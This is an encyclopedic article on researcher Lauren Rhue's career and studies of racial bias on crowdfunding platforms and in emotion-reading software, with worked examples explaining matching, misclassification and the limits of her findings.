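# Lauren Rhue: her career and her research on bias in AI and online platforms

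## Training, academic posts and fields of research

Lauren Rhue is an information systems researcher at the University of Maryland, where she holds the rank of assistant professor in the Robert H. Smith School of Business. She studies how digital technology affects people's economic opportunities, and especially whether online platforms and AI systems treat racial groups differently. Journalists know her mainly for a paper she circulated in 2018, for which she ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs that read emotions from faces. She found that both programs assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players.

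The paper got attention quickly. In January 2019 Rhue wrote about it for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The same month, according to her November 2019 CV, the New York Times mentioned her in an article about Facebook and facial recognition, and Forbes mentioned her in one about a new Amazon AI service. NBC News has also cited the study, according to the Smith School of Business' *Facial Recognition Flaws and Deepfake Solutions* (2025). The school's article presents the study as work on facial recognition and mentions it alongside the wrongful arrests of Black men, which confuses two technologies. Facial recognition software identifies people, and a false identification can lead to a wrongful arrest. Rhue tested emotion AI, which assigns emotion labels or scores to a face and doesn't need to identify the person.

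### Career, teaching and service

Rhue earned a bachelor's degree in management science and engineering from Stanford University in 2004. She then spent three years as an analyst in the New York office of Digitas, a digital marketing agency, where by her own account she cut the cost of acquiring a customer by an average of 20 percent for Virgin Mobile USA, American Express and AOL. She also designed experiments there, including A/B tests, which show two versions of an advertisement or web page to randomly chosen groups and compare the responses, and full factorial tests, which try every combination of several changes. In 2007 she moved to DonorsChoose.org, a charity site where teachers request funding for classroom projects, and analyzed how donors behaved.

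She began a doctorate at New York University's Stern School of Business in 2008 and finished it in 2014. She did much of her work there with Arun Sundararajan, a Stern professor who studies digital markets. Their first joint conference paper, in 2010, was about networks and online charitable giving, a subject she knew from her last job. Another, on digital access, political networks and the spread of democracy, came out in the journal *Social Networks* in 2013. A third was about "digital visibility", or what happens to consumers' choices when other people can see them online. Rhue lists a talk on that project in June 2012, and *MIS Quarterly*, one of the leading journals in the field, had accepted the paper by November 2019. Information systems researchers often circulate work as conference papers and working papers well before a journal accepts it. The 2018 paper on emotion-reading software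 also first circulated as a working paper.

Rhue was a research intern at Facebook from January to March 2014. She proposed an experiment to test a theory about reciprocity and friendship, and developed a method for studying "audience selection", presumably how users decide who sees what they post. That July she joined the Wake Forest School of Business in North Carolina as a visiting assistant professor. In July 2016 Wake Forest made her a regular assistant professor and gave her a fellowship for rising faculty. She moved to Maryland in August 2019.

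The Smith School of Business still listed her as an assistant professor on its page *Lauren Rhue* in March 2026, and her Coursera instructor profile, also titled *Lauren Rhue*, gave the same rank in June.

At Wake Forest she served on the committee that planned a new master's degree in business analytics, then taught much of the program and won its teaching award for 2016–17. Her required courses included data visualization, where students used the charting program Tableau and the statistical language R, and Analytics in Society, which covered the ethical and legal implications of data. She first taught Analytics in Society in the fall of 2016, two years before she circulated the emotion paper. At Maryland she offered undergraduates an elective in data visualization in the spring of 2020.

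As a doctoral student, Rhue served longest with the PhD Project, a program created to bring more Black, Hispanic and Native American professors into business schools. In its association for information systems doctoral students, she was secretary in 2011–12, vice president in 2012–13, president in 2013–14 and past president until 2015. She was later an associate editor for the International Conference on Information Systems, the field's main annual meeting, for three consecutive years.

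### From social networks to AI

Information systems is the business-school field that studies how people, firms and markets use digital technology. While a computer scientist might build a better program for recommending products, an information systems researcher is more likely to ask whether shoppers follow the recommendations, which sellers gain, and whether the site should tell shoppers how the program works. Researchers often study a platform's own records, using methods largely from econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use to separate causes from coincidences.

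Rhue's early papers were about networks and influence, including work on the image-sharing site Pinterest and on Facebook gifts. In 2011 she and Joseph Reagle published a paper on gender bias in Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Race became central to her work from 2015, with her studies of crowdfunding, in which people raise money for a project from many strangers online. Her work in 2018 included the emotion paper and two papers on cryptocurrencies. One of these, with K. Ford, was about the limits of transparency as a way of winning trust. In spring 2019 she lectured on bias in facial recognition to legal diversity groups at Bank of America and J.P. Morgan Chase. By late 2019 she listed her main interests as the effects of AI and of peer-to-peer platforms, where individuals deal directly with one another.

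Rhue's move to AI looks less abrupt when her papers are compared, because they all measure how information shown on a screen affects people's behavior. In the work on digital visibility, people choose differently because others are watching. In the crowdfunding studies, backers see a photograph that suggests a creator's race. In her later experiments on anchoring, the pull of a first number on a later judgment, people see an AI's score before giving their own. She also returns to transparency in some of the AI experiments, where she tells people how accurate or fair the scores are.

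Rhue's stated outlook has changed little since 2019, when her WashingTech Podcast biography described an interest in the economic implications of technology platforms for "traditionally disadvantaged populations". The Smith School of Business used the same phrase in 2026 and added that she believes in technology as a force for positive economic change.

### Matching, and what it leaves open

Rhue's experiments at Digitas had the advantage of random assignment, which much of her academic work lacks. When a firm randomly assigns visitors to two versions of a page, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to record. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a race, so to find out whether race explains a gap in outcomes, they often have to use existing data, in which the groups usually differ in other ways too.

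One way to deal with this is matching, in which the researcher compares members of two groups who are alike on measured traits, so that those traits cannot explain the difference between the groups. Two of Rhue's studies depend on matching. Suppose a website for used bicycles carries 100 listings from sellers in group A and 100 from sellers in group B, and the researcher counts how many from each group sell within a week.

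| | Group A listings | Group A sold | Group B listings | Group B sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer bicycles | 80 | 56 (70%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Older bicycles | 20 | 6 (30%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 62 (62%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

The raw gap is 26 percentage points. But group B's sellers have more old bicycles, which sell slowly whoever owns them, so the researcher pairs each group B listing with a group A listing of the same age class. The group A listings paired with group B's 40 newer bicycles sell 70 percent of the time, for 28 sales, and those paired with its 60 older ones sell 30 percent of the time, for 18 sales. In total, 46 of the 100 matched group A listings sell, compared with 36 of group B's 100. The gap shrinks to 10 points, and the age of the bicycles accounts for the other 16.

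In the second row, Group A has only 20 older bicycles, so each is matched three times, and a few unusual sales among them would change the result a good deal. The researcher could instead drop the listings that lack a partner of their own, but then the answer would cover fewer sellers. Each added trait makes partners scarcer, so a researcher who also wants to match brand, price and neighborhood will soon run out of exact matches and have to use close ones.

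Matching cannot rule out a difference that nobody measured. If group B's bicycles are rustier than group A's of the same age, and the website doesn't record rust, some or all of the remaining 10 points could be due to buyers avoiding rust. If group B's bicycles are instead in better condition, the true penalty is larger than 10 points. More listings would not help, because they would all have the same unrecorded difference.

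The choice of traits to match on also matters. If group B's sellers expect buyers to avoid them, they may cut their prices in advance. Matching on price would then compare a good bicycle from group B with a worse one from group A. The two might sell equally fast, and the result would show no disadvantage even though group B's sellers had accepted lower prices. So a reader has to ask whether the researcher had good reason to match on each trait, as well as whether she left any out.

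### Recent work and the "How Far Is Fair?" project

Since 2024, Rhue's announced projects have been about generative AI and people who work alongside AI. The program of the Smith School of Business' *AI Symposium on Design and Governance*, held in January 2024, included a study of how human mental health counselors on an online forum react to AI counterparts, by Rhue, her colleague Jui Ramaprasad and the doctoral student Gujie Li. Rhue sat on a faculty panel at the following year's symposium, where an engineer in the audience asked about AI in manufacturing. According to the Smith School of Business' *2nd Annual AI Symposium Addresses the Challenges and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she answered that a big difficulty is making sure a factory can produce what the AI designs, and compared this to hallucination, in which a model presents false output as fact.

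Of Rhue's projects, "How Far Is Fair? Measuring Legal Boundaries in AI-Generated Content" has the most detailed public plan. Rhue asks how different an AI-generated text has to be from a copyrighted original to count as fair use rather than a derivative work. In May 2025 the university's new AI institute gave her one of its individual faculty awards, which range from $5,000 to $20,000 (Smith School of Business, *Smith Faculty Receive UMD Grants for AI Research Projects*, 2025). A week later the school added an internal grant for the same project and named two collaborators, Bertrand Stoffel and Il-Horn Hann, an information systems professor at the school. The announcement did not include grant amounts (Smith School of Business, *20 Faculty Teams Awarded Smith Internal Research Grants*, 2025). Rhue does not appear to have published results from the project as of December 2026.

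The University of Maryland described Rhue's plan when it announced the first grant. She would have an AI system write texts in the style of particular writers and works, then ask experts how similar the results were to the originals. Next, she would combine several similarity metrics into one measure of distance and check it in experiments with intellectual property experts and law students. Finally, she would fine-tune existing large language models (train them further) to spot copyright violations.

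Asking people early on is sensible because the obvious metrics disagree. A chapter that retells a novel scene by scene in new words shares few strings of characters with it but may still take a great deal from it. A long original story with one copied page scores as mostly different, even though that page is copied. *Rethinking Literary Plagiarism in LLMs through the Lens of Copyright Laws*, a paper by other researchers, argues that comparing texts character by character covers less than the law does, and uses a language model to judge how similar generated book passages are to the originals. Rhue's plan gives more weight to human judgment, both before and after she builds the measure.

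The legal question is harder to express as a distance between texts. American law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to make derivative works, which are new works based on an older one, such as translations or sequels. Fair use is a defense that permits some unlicensed uses. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the harm to the original's market. Only the amount taken resembles a distance between texts. The same borrowed paragraph may be fair in a parody and unfair in a rival edition. A text that differs enough from the original does not infringe, so its maker does not need the defense.

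A distance measure would probably be most useful for the earlier question of whether two works are "substantially similar", which courts still consider. Whitford (2026) reported in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* that judges were still requiring copyright owners to make a plausible case for such similarity before a claim about derivative AI output could proceed. Copyright also protects a writer's expression but not their style, so a good measure would have to score a convincing imitation of style as far from the original even when it sounds close.

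In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, the law professor Matthew Sag argues that the copyright boundary for generative AI will be irregular, because models differ in how much they memorize, the legal standard of similarity differs between creative media, and several copyright doctrines interact. Rhue avoids the differences between media by studying only text. The other two problems are reasons not to treat any single cutoff as the legal limit, even if her measure agrees well with the experts. Agreement with experts and law students would also show only that the measure matches their opinions, and judges and juries might rule differently.

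The university said less-established writers might benefit, since they often lack the money to enforce their copyright. A program that flags suspicious text could save them the cost of finding it, but they would still have to pay for the lawsuit.

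## Studies of online platforms and race in crowdfunding

For their 2011 paper on Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Rhue and Joseph Reagle looked up thousands of names from six sources of notable people in both works and compared how often women and men had articles and how long the articles were. Wikipedia covered more of the people, at greater length, and usually had more articles on women than Britannica did. But relative to Britannica, Wikipedia was more likely to lack an article on a woman than on a man. Wikipedia is much larger, so it can have more articles on women in total even if its additional coverage favors men. Article length did not differ consistently by gender in either work.

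Rhue's long project with Arun Sundararajan on digital visibility was published as *Playing to the Crowd?* (Rhue and Sundararajan, 2019). They studied a platform built solely for people to show each other their purchases, with optional comments. Because friends often buy similar things anyway, the researchers used matching and fixed effects, which remove whatever stays constant about a given user, for example. They also built a text-based measure of how similar two products were. They found that other users influenced which purchases a person disclosed, even when they had no stated relationship with that person. They also found a relationship between comments and the similarity of disclosed purchases, which they took as a sign that people play to an audience. The data cover only the purchases people chose to show, so they are better evidence about self-presentation than about shopping. Someone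 who hides a dull purchase and displays an exciting one may have bought exactly what they would have bought in private.

### Racial cues on Kickstarter

Kickstarter is a crowdfunding site for creative projects such as films, games and albums. A creator sets a goal and a deadline, and backers pledge money, usually in return for the finished product or another reward. Backers pay only if pledges reach the goal by the deadline, so researchers have a clear outcome to study. Each project's public page also shows them much of what backers saw.

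Rhue did her first study in this area alone. For the conference paper *Who Gets Started on Kickstarter?* (Rhue, 2015), she ran photographs from 138,778 projects through software that estimates race from a face. The paper calls this facial recognition, but sorting faces by race is facial analysis. She analyzed photographs on project pages separately from those on creators' profiles, and matched projects by category, such as music or technology. Projects that showed Black people succeeded less often, as did projects by Black fundraisers. The effect was larger for the fundraiser's race than for the race of the people shown.

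Rhue worked with Jessica Clark, an information systems researcher at Maryland, to extend the study to the wording of the projects. Clark described their working paper in *Overcome Crowdfunding Discrimination* (2018), an article from Smith Brain Trust, the business school's news service. The researchers had compiled a table of words that correlate strongly with a fundraiser's race. Black fundraisers disproportionately used "Africa", "jazz" and "hip-hop", while "Oregon", "coffee" and "rock and roll" were more typical of white fundraisers. The wording differed even among projects about Black subjects, where Black fundraisers more often used "community", "God" and "youth", and white fundraisers more often used "hope", "charity" and "help".

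The race that a photograph suggested had the most meaningful effect on success, but the text also mattered considerably. White fundraisers did better than Black ones, and Asian fundraisers did best. Clark attributed this to the "model minority" stereotype that Asians are smarter and work harder.

The journal article came four years later and divided the evidence up differently. Rhue and Clark (2022), in *Who Are You and What Are You Selling?*, used more than 100,000 Kickstarter projects and separated cues about the creator from cues about the product. A cookbook of Senegalese recipes has a product cue whoever wrote it, and a Black inventor's profile picture is a creator cue even if the invention is a bicycle lamp. Within each category they also separated photographs from text, which makes four kinds of cue. For each kind they compared projects that had the cue with similar projects. The direction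 of the results depended on the group:

| What the cue is about | Cue of Black identity | Cue of Asian identity |
|---|---|---|
| The creator | Lower success | Lower success |
| The product | Lower success | Higher success |

Sometimes the cues conflicted, such as when a creator of one race sold a product that suggested another. In those cases, the outcome was closer to the one associated with the race the product suggested. Projects with no racial cue did better than projects with Black or Asian cues.

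The result for Black creators is the same in all three versions of the work, but the result for Asian creators changes. In the 2018 version they were the most successful group, while in the 2022 version a cue that the creator was Asian was associated with lower success. If the "model minority" stereotype helps Asian fundraisers, it should do so through the creator's perceived race, but the later paper reports a disadvantage there. Part of the change may come from the comparison used, since a group can have a high overall success rate because it launches the kinds of projects that usually succeed, and still do worse than other people with similar projects.

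The findings also differ on whether the creator or the product matters more. In the 2015 paper, the creator's race had a larger effect than the race of the people in project photographs. In the 2022 study, the product mattered more when the two didn't match. These results don't strictly conflict, because mismatched projects could behave differently from the rest, but the 2015 paper alone suggests that backers care mostly about who the creator is.

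### Discrimination and unmeasured differences

Rhue and Clark used propensity score matching, which gets around the shortage of exact partners that comes with matching on many traits. The researcher first estimates, from a project's measured traits, the probability that it has a given cue. In symbols, with T = 1 for a project that has the cue and X for its measured traits, the propensity score is

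e(X) = P(T = 1 | X).

The method then pairs each project that has the cue with one that lacks it but has nearly the same score. A documentary and a board game could be paired if each had a score of 0.2. Across many pairs, the projects with and without the cue have about the same mix of measured traits, such as category and size. The estimate is the average difference in success within the pairs.

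Unmeasured traits are still a problem, and some matter a great deal on Kickstarter. A creator's friends and relatives often make the first pledges, so if Black creators know fewer people with money to spare, their projects will fail more often even if every stranger on the site ignores race. That would be a racial disadvantage, but not discrimination by backers.

The product cues are even harder to interpret. A backer who passes over a gospel album may just not like gospel. Most of Kickstarter's backers are white, so products that appeal mainly to Black buyers could struggle even if no backer is biased against the creator. Similarly, a taste for Japanese comics would help projects with Asian product cues but not an Asian creator who sells something else. The disadvantage associated with creator cues is therefore better evidence of discrimination. When creator and product cues conflict, outcomes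 follow the product, which makes demand a serious alternative explanation for the other results. On the charity site DonorsChoose, where Rhue once worked, Amin Sabzehzar and his co-authors compared appeals that highlight students from low-income families with those that highlight students from racial minorities. According to Tulane University's *What crowdfunding reveals about equity appeals* (2026), these appeals do not all work in the same way, and some may backfire.

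The evidence that anonymity helps has a similar weakness. Some pages show no face because the creator is a company with a logo, and a company may have more experience and a larger budget than a person working alone. Clark also thought that replacing a profile picture is easy but removing every racial signal from a project description is "almost impossible", and that a page revealing nothing about its creator can look untrustworthy. The 2022 result suggests that this distrust does little harm to anonymous projects on average, but it doesn't show what would happen if a particular Black creator took her picture down.

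An experiment can control for unmeasured differences, because the researcher can show people the same project and change only the founder. In *The Colorblind Crowd?* (2017), entrepreneurship researchers Peter Younkin and Venkat Kuppuswamy combined experiments of this kind with an analysis of 7,617 real projects. They found that Black men were significantly less likely to reach their goals than similar white founders. In the experiments, prospective supporters rated identical projects as lower in quality when the founder was a Black man.

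In their second study, they randomly assigned 326 people to one of three web pages for a real Kickstarter product, a wooden tray with a phone charger, and asked them to recommend a price. According to Northeastern University's *Racial bias matters on crowdfunding sites like Indiegogo, Kickstarter, and GoFundMe*, people who saw a white founder recommended an average of $29.11, and people who saw a Black founder recommended $22.99, 21 percent less. The third page had the same Black founder but stressed his race in the text, and the average rose to $25.21. Kuppuswamy suggested that a strong signal of race makes people feel they ought to be "politically correct".

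Younkin and Kuppuswamy then added a line to the page about the cost of the materials and the time it took to make each tray, and the price difference disappeared. People had apparently assumed that a Black founder spent less on his product. If they had simply disliked buying from him, the added line should not have helped much.

In the pricing experiment, nobody had to buy a tray, and one photograph stood for each race, so other differences between the two men's faces, such as expression, could have affected the results. Stone, in *Addressing Racial Inequities in Crowdfunding*, describes research by Elham Yazdani, Anindita Chakravarty and Jeffrey Inman on the charity site GoFundMe, where racial stereotypes about emotional expressiveness in campaign pictures led to unequal donations. The experiments and Rhue's data have different weaknesses. Younkin and Kuppuswamy show that a founder's race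 can change how people judge the same product, and Rhue and Clark show that real projects with Black cues fail more often. The two findings are very probably related, though neither pair can say how much of the gap on Kickstarter comes from backers.

A later study gets closer to an answer by following the gap over time. Bai, Kerr and colleagues (2024), in *Everyone Steps Back?*, collected 150,282 projects by American creators from 2009 to 2021 and inferred each creator's race from their name. They compared the results with an index of how often newspapers wrote about migration together with fear. When the index was in the lower half of its range, minority creators succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than white creators. When it was in the top quarter, the gap was 9.2 points. (About 49 percent of all projects succeeded.)

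Most of the unmeasured differences that could bias Rhue's results, such as a creator's talent or her relatives' wealth, change little from quarter to quarter as the newspaper index rises and falls. Bai and colleagues checked this by comparing projects by the same creator, using 14,722 people who had launched at least two. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a 2.7 percent relative fall in minority creators' success, compared with 3.9 percent in the full sample. They also scored the projects' quality with a machine learning model and with ChatGPT. Both scores predicted success well, but neither explained the widening gap.

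That makes backers the most likely cause of the change, but a steady difference in creators' networks or budgets could still help explain the gap that remains in calm periods. The researchers also held the funding goal constant in their main analysis, which hides some of the disadvantage if minority creators ask for less because they expect little support.

Because of Kickstarter's all-or-nothing rule, a modest change in backers' behavior can have a large effect. In the same data, 5 percent of projects with ten or fewer backers succeeded, compared with 58 percent of those with 11 to 20 and 86 percent of those with more. A creator who gets 15 backers instead of 25 is therefore much less likely to succeed. Support fell about as much in liberal cities as in conservative places.

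Public attention can also help. Bai and colleagues cite research in which Black-owned restaurants gained customers after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. University of Houston's *How Crowdfunding, Race and Social Movements Collide in Food Entrepreneurship* describes a similar effect in crowdfunding, where a campaign that fits a social movement can temporarily close some of the gap. Estimates of the racial gap on Kickstarter therefore depend partly on the years studied. This may be another reason Rhue's results for Asian creators changed between versions, though that is only a guess.

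### Errors in classifying race

Rhue's results also depend on software and word lists that sometimes get race wrong, and even low error rates can shrink the measured gap. Suppose 900 white creators succeed 50 percent of the time and 100 Black creators succeed 35 percent of the time, a true gap of 15 points. If the software labels 10 percent of the Black creators as white and 2 percent of the white creators as Black, the group labeled Black has 90 Black creators and 18 white ones, and its success rate is 37.5 percent. The group labeled white has a success rate of 49.8 percent, so the measured gap is about 12 points.

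If all the mistakes were random like these, Rhue's results would understate the gap, because random mistakes make it look smaller and distort the smaller group's results most. But mistakes may also depend on the quality of the project. Software has more trouble with dark or blurred photographs, which careless creators are more likely to post. If the software tends to classify people in dark photographs as Black, it will put some badly prepared campaigns by white creators in the Black group, making the gap look larger. Software of this kind may also make more mistakes with some racial groups than with others, a problem Rhue studied directly in her work on emotion AI.

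Word lists have a different problem, which is that a word like "jazz" indicates race only because Black fundraisers use it more, and it indicates much more about the project. Unless the researcher compares jazz albums with other music, the results for that word will also reflect anything distinctive about raising money for jazz. Rhue and Clark could at least compare text with images, since poor lighting can't affect the text and a musical genre can't affect how software analyzes a face.

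The right way to classify race also depends on the study's question. In a study of discrimination, software should classify creators by the race backers perceive, even when backers are wrong, because they react to that perception. A study of who gets money needs the creator's actual identity. The name-based method that Bai and colleagues used has trouble with both, because many Black and white Americans have similar names. It classed only 1.1 percent of creators as Black, far below Black people's share of the population, probably in part because it counted some Black creators as white. Even so, the racial bias they measured against Black creators was about twice that against Hispanic creators. Asian creators did slightly better than white creators in normal times, which is closer to Rhue and Clark's 2018 result than to their 2022 result. Bai and colleagues got similar results overall when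 they inferred race from pictures.

### Staff picks and predictive models

Kickstarter's staff give some projects a "Projects We Love" label, which makes them easier to find. Rhue and Clark found almost no racial disparity in success among these projects, but they also found that the staff gave the label "very disproportionately" to white and Asian fundraisers. Clark concluded that the platform has to act, because almost anything creators do to hide their race can count against them.

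The equal success rates are encouraging and fit Younkin and Kuppuswamy's view that endorsements reduce bias, but they could also come from how the staff select projects. If the staff pick only outstanding projects by Black creators but merely good ones by white creators, the Black creators' projects should succeed more often. Equal rates would then mean that backers were still biased against Black creators.

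Bai and colleagues' findings on staff picks look different, with minority creators as likely as white creators to get the label in calm periods but less likely in tense ones. The two studies' findings may be compatible, because Bai and colleagues put Black, Hispanic and Asian creators in one group. So few creators were classed as Black that even a large disadvantage for them would barely change the group's average.

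Rhue later found that a platform could use predictive models to recommend more projects by Black creators without lowering the success rate. Such models use data from past projects to estimate a new project's chance of success. For example, if the ten weakest recommended projects each had a 60 percent chance of reaching their goals, replacing them with ten overlooked projects by Black creators with the same chance would leave the expected number of successes unchanged. The finding is also evidence that the platform's existing recommendations left out good projects.

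A model trained on past campaigns to predict success will tend to underrate projects by Black creators, because some of the backers in those campaigns may have discriminated. If the model still recommends more of these projects than Kickstarter did before, the existing recommendations were leaving out projects that looked good even by a biased standard. Old records don't show how an overlooked project would have done with a recommendation, since a recommendation itself brings in backers. Kickstarter could find out by recommending some overlooked projects at random and comparing them with those it didn't recommend.

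This finding fits Rhue's wider view that technology can widen financial inclusion by bringing money and services to people whom banks and investors tend to overlook. *An Overview of Crowd-based Markets and Racial Discrimination* (Rhue, 2018) reviews the research on sites such as Airbnb, Uber and Kickstarter and identifies automation as the most promising new way to reduce discrimination by the crowd. Automation is appealing because a platform can inspect and change a model's recommendations, which it can't do with the private judgments of thousands of backers.

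Clark thought Kickstarter would gain financially from helping Black fundraisers, who were significantly more likely to bring in people who had never backed a project. By 2023, the company's own data showed that creators of color were not getting the traction they should, according to Fortune (2023). Rhue has been less confident that self-interest will be enough to make platforms act. In 2019 she argued that their economic incentives conflict with enforcing their own rules against discrimination, and she called on governments and citizens, as well as the platforms, to promote protections.

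## The test of emotion-reading software on basketball players' photographs

In her Kickstarter studies, Rhue used face-analysis software to sort creators by race. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), she tested whether this kind of software scores Black and white faces differently. Some employers had begun asking applicants to answer set questions on video and using software to analyze the recordings. Other companies were developing software to scan crowds for threats, with doubt and anger as the warning signs.

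Rhue needed photographs of people who differed in race but in little else. She explained in The Conversation that she chose 400 official NBA portraits from the 2016–17 season because the players looked at the camera and were similar in clothing, athleticism, age and gender.

Rhue ran the portraits through Face++, a service from a Chinese facial recognition company, and through Microsoft's Face API. Both score each face on several emotions, and Face++ also scores how much the person is smiling. Her main example was a pair of smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white.

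| | Collison | Hayward |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ smile score (out of 100) | 48.7 | 48.1 |
| Face++ happiness | 39.2% | 59.7% |
| Face++ anger | 27% | 0.13% |
| Face API happiness | 93% | 98% |
| Face API contempt | A small amount | None |

Face++ gave the two men almost the same smile score, but its anger score for Collison was about 200 times Hayward's. On average across all the portraits, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Face API scored them as three times as contemptuous.

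### Comparing players with similar smiles

Those averages could mean that the Black players smiled less, so Rhue matched players on their smiles. She used coarsened exact matching, which divides a trait's values into bands and compares only people in the same band. For example, a researcher might compare players with smile scores between 40 and 50 only with one another. Wider bands make matches easier to find but allow larger differences between the people in each band.

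After the matching, both programs still gave Black players more anger or contempt, but in different ways. For a smile of size s, the gap can be written as

g(s) = average negative score of Black players with smile s − average negative score of white players with smile s.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players at every level of smiling. Face API scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as the smiles widened. In her article for The Conversation, Rhue wrote that both programs scored Black players more negatively "no matter how much they smiled", but in her paper's results this was true only of Face++.

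Rhue concluded that until the software treats faces alike, Black people may need to exaggerate their smiles. She connected this to research on emotional labor, the work of displaying the feelings a job calls for. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022), she gave the example of a Black sales associate who has to be "over the top friendly" to seem pleasant. A wide smile would have removed the gap on Face API, but on Face++ a Black applicant who smiled as widely as a white one would still tend to score as angrier.

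### Average scores and angry labels

The ratio in Rhue's article compares Black and white players' average anger scores, but Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* misreports it as a difference in frequency, stating that Face++ identified Black players as angry "twice as often" as white players. Suppose ten Black players each have an anger score of 10 percent, ten white players each have a score of 5 percent, and every player's highest score is for happiness. The Black players' average anger score is twice as high, but the program has not labeled any player angry. The Black players' average would also be 10 percent if one of them scored 100 and the other nine scored zero.

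Scientific American also applied the threefold contempt ratio only to ambiguous expressions, while Rhue's article gives it for all the pictures. The ratio therefore comes from before the matching, and some of it may reflect real differences in how much the players smiled. Rhue wrote that the average scores were much closer among players with similar expressions, though still noticeably different.

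Her article doesn't give the averages behind the ratios, and a large ratio can come from two tiny numbers, such as contempt scores of 0.3 and 0.1 percent. Whether such a gap does harm depends on how a customer uses the scores. An employer who looks only at each applicant's top emotion might never notice the gap. A security system that flags the highest anger scores in a crowd could pick out many more Black people, even if most of the scores were low.

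### Limits of the portraits

The Face++ comparison depends on the program's own smile score, which could also be biased. If Face++ underrates Black players' smiles, a Black player with a score of 48 is smiling more widely than a white player with the same score, and the true gap in anger is larger than the measured one. If it overrates them, the true gap is smaller. Carsten Schwemmer and his colleagues found a large error of this type in 2020, when they ran pictures of members of Congress through several services. They counted 86 percent of the men and 91 percent of the women as smiling. Google's service gave the "smile" label to more than 90 percent of the women but fewer than 25 percent of the men, according to Scientific American.

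A smile is also only part of an expression. Two men with the same smile may hold their brows differently, and one may have a beard or stand in worse light. If these details differed on average between the Black and white players, the software could have responded to them instead of to race. The result would still be bad for the Black players, but it would have a different cause and need a different fix.

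A cleaner test would change the apparent race of a face without changing its expression. Rhue's colleague Siva Viswanathan ran such a test of pain ratings with Balaji Padmanabhan and Yizhi Liu. They used deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images) to vary a patient's race or age while keeping the facial movements that a standard pain scale measures. White patients still received higher pain ratings than Black patients, according to the Smith School of Business.

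Rhue's sample is also narrow. It covers men in one sport and two racial categories, so it provides no evidence about women or other racial groups, such as Asian people. Most NBA players are Black, so the white group was probably small. The portraits are posed, and players may choose to look tough in them. The paper is 11 pages long, and her school still called it a working paper in 2022.

Nobody recorded what the players felt, so the study can't show which scores were wrong. Collison, for example, may have been annoyed with the photographer. But Rhue's main finding doesn't depend on knowing how each player felt, because she compared groups of players with similar smiles, and there is no obvious reason why the Black players would have been angrier. The finding is good evidence that two widely used programs scored these Black players more harshly, but weaker evidence of how large the gap would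 be for other people or in photographs taken on the street.

### The 2025 audit with FairFace

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tried to go further than Rhue, whose audit they described as having a small test dataset and only two race labels. They used FairFace, a collection of 108,000 face images that human annotators had sorted into seven groups by apparent race. Rina Khan and Catherine Stinson, of Queen's University in Canada, did not test commercial services. They chose two high-scoring research models, each trained on a different public dataset of labeled expressions, AffectNet or RAF-DB. (Their abstract mentions three models, but the paper reports results for two.)

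Khan and Stinson first checked the training datasets, AffectNet and RAF-DB, which are both supposed to contain natural expressions. In random samples of about 380 images from each, they judged 46.5 percent of the AffectNet images and 35.3 percent of the RAF-DB images to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the lips moved but the cheeks did not rise. For other expressions, they relied on clues such as a recognizable actor or a plain studio background. Programs perform differently on posed and spontaneous expressions, so a program that scores well on data like this may not do as well on a real crowd. Rhue's portraits, which were all posed, have the same problem. If expressions are more often ambiguous in daily life than in a portrait studio, the pattern she found in Microsoft's program would matter more in daily life.

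Khan and Stinson then ran both models on FairFace and sampled up to 50 images for each combination of race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in total. They counted how many of the faces that the models had labelled with anger, sadness, contempt or disgust were in fact smiling or neutral.

| Apparent race | Negative predictions that were smiling faces | Negative predictions that were neutral faces |
|---|---|---|
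| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% (difference from white not significant) | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Middle Eastern | Difference from white not significant | 51.4% |

Smiling or neutral faces accounted for 84 percent of the negative predictions for Black people and 56 percent of those for white people. So when the models assigned a negative emotion to a Black face, there was usually no visible reason for it. The figures for the other groups add to Rhue's study by suggesting that the problem isn't confined to Black faces.

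Khan and Stinson conclude from these percentages that the models were more likely to assign a negative emotion to a smiling person if that person wasn't white. However, the percentages measure the share of negative predictions that were smiling faces, which also depends on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5 percent of smiling faces and 40 percent of other faces, whatever the person's race. In a group of 1,000 people where half are smiling, it gives negative labels to 25 smiling people and 200 others, so 11 percent of the negative predictions are smiling faces. If 800 of the 1,000 are smiling, the numbers are 40 and 80, and the share is 33 percent, even though the model gives smiling faces a negative label at the same rate in both groups.

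Khan and Stinson could settle this by counting the smiling faces of each race in the whole collection. Until someone does, the audit supports Rhue's finding but doesn't quite replicate it, because she compared people with similar smiles.

The audit also does not establish the cause. Rhue told Scientific American that the problem probably came from biased labels on the images used to train the programs. (Microsoft and Face++ did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.) Her explanation is plausible, because the programs learn to copy human judgments, and people tend to judge expressions more negatively on faces of another race. Khan and Stinson hoped to look for such bias in the labels of their two datasets. But only 4 percent of the images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few for a reliable comparison, and this shortage may itself be part of the cause.

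### Whether a face reveals an emotion

A company could answer Rhue's criticism by retraining its program until Black and white people with the same expression got the same scores. A more basic objection is that an expression may not reveal what the person feels, so even the retrained program could be wrong about most people's emotions.

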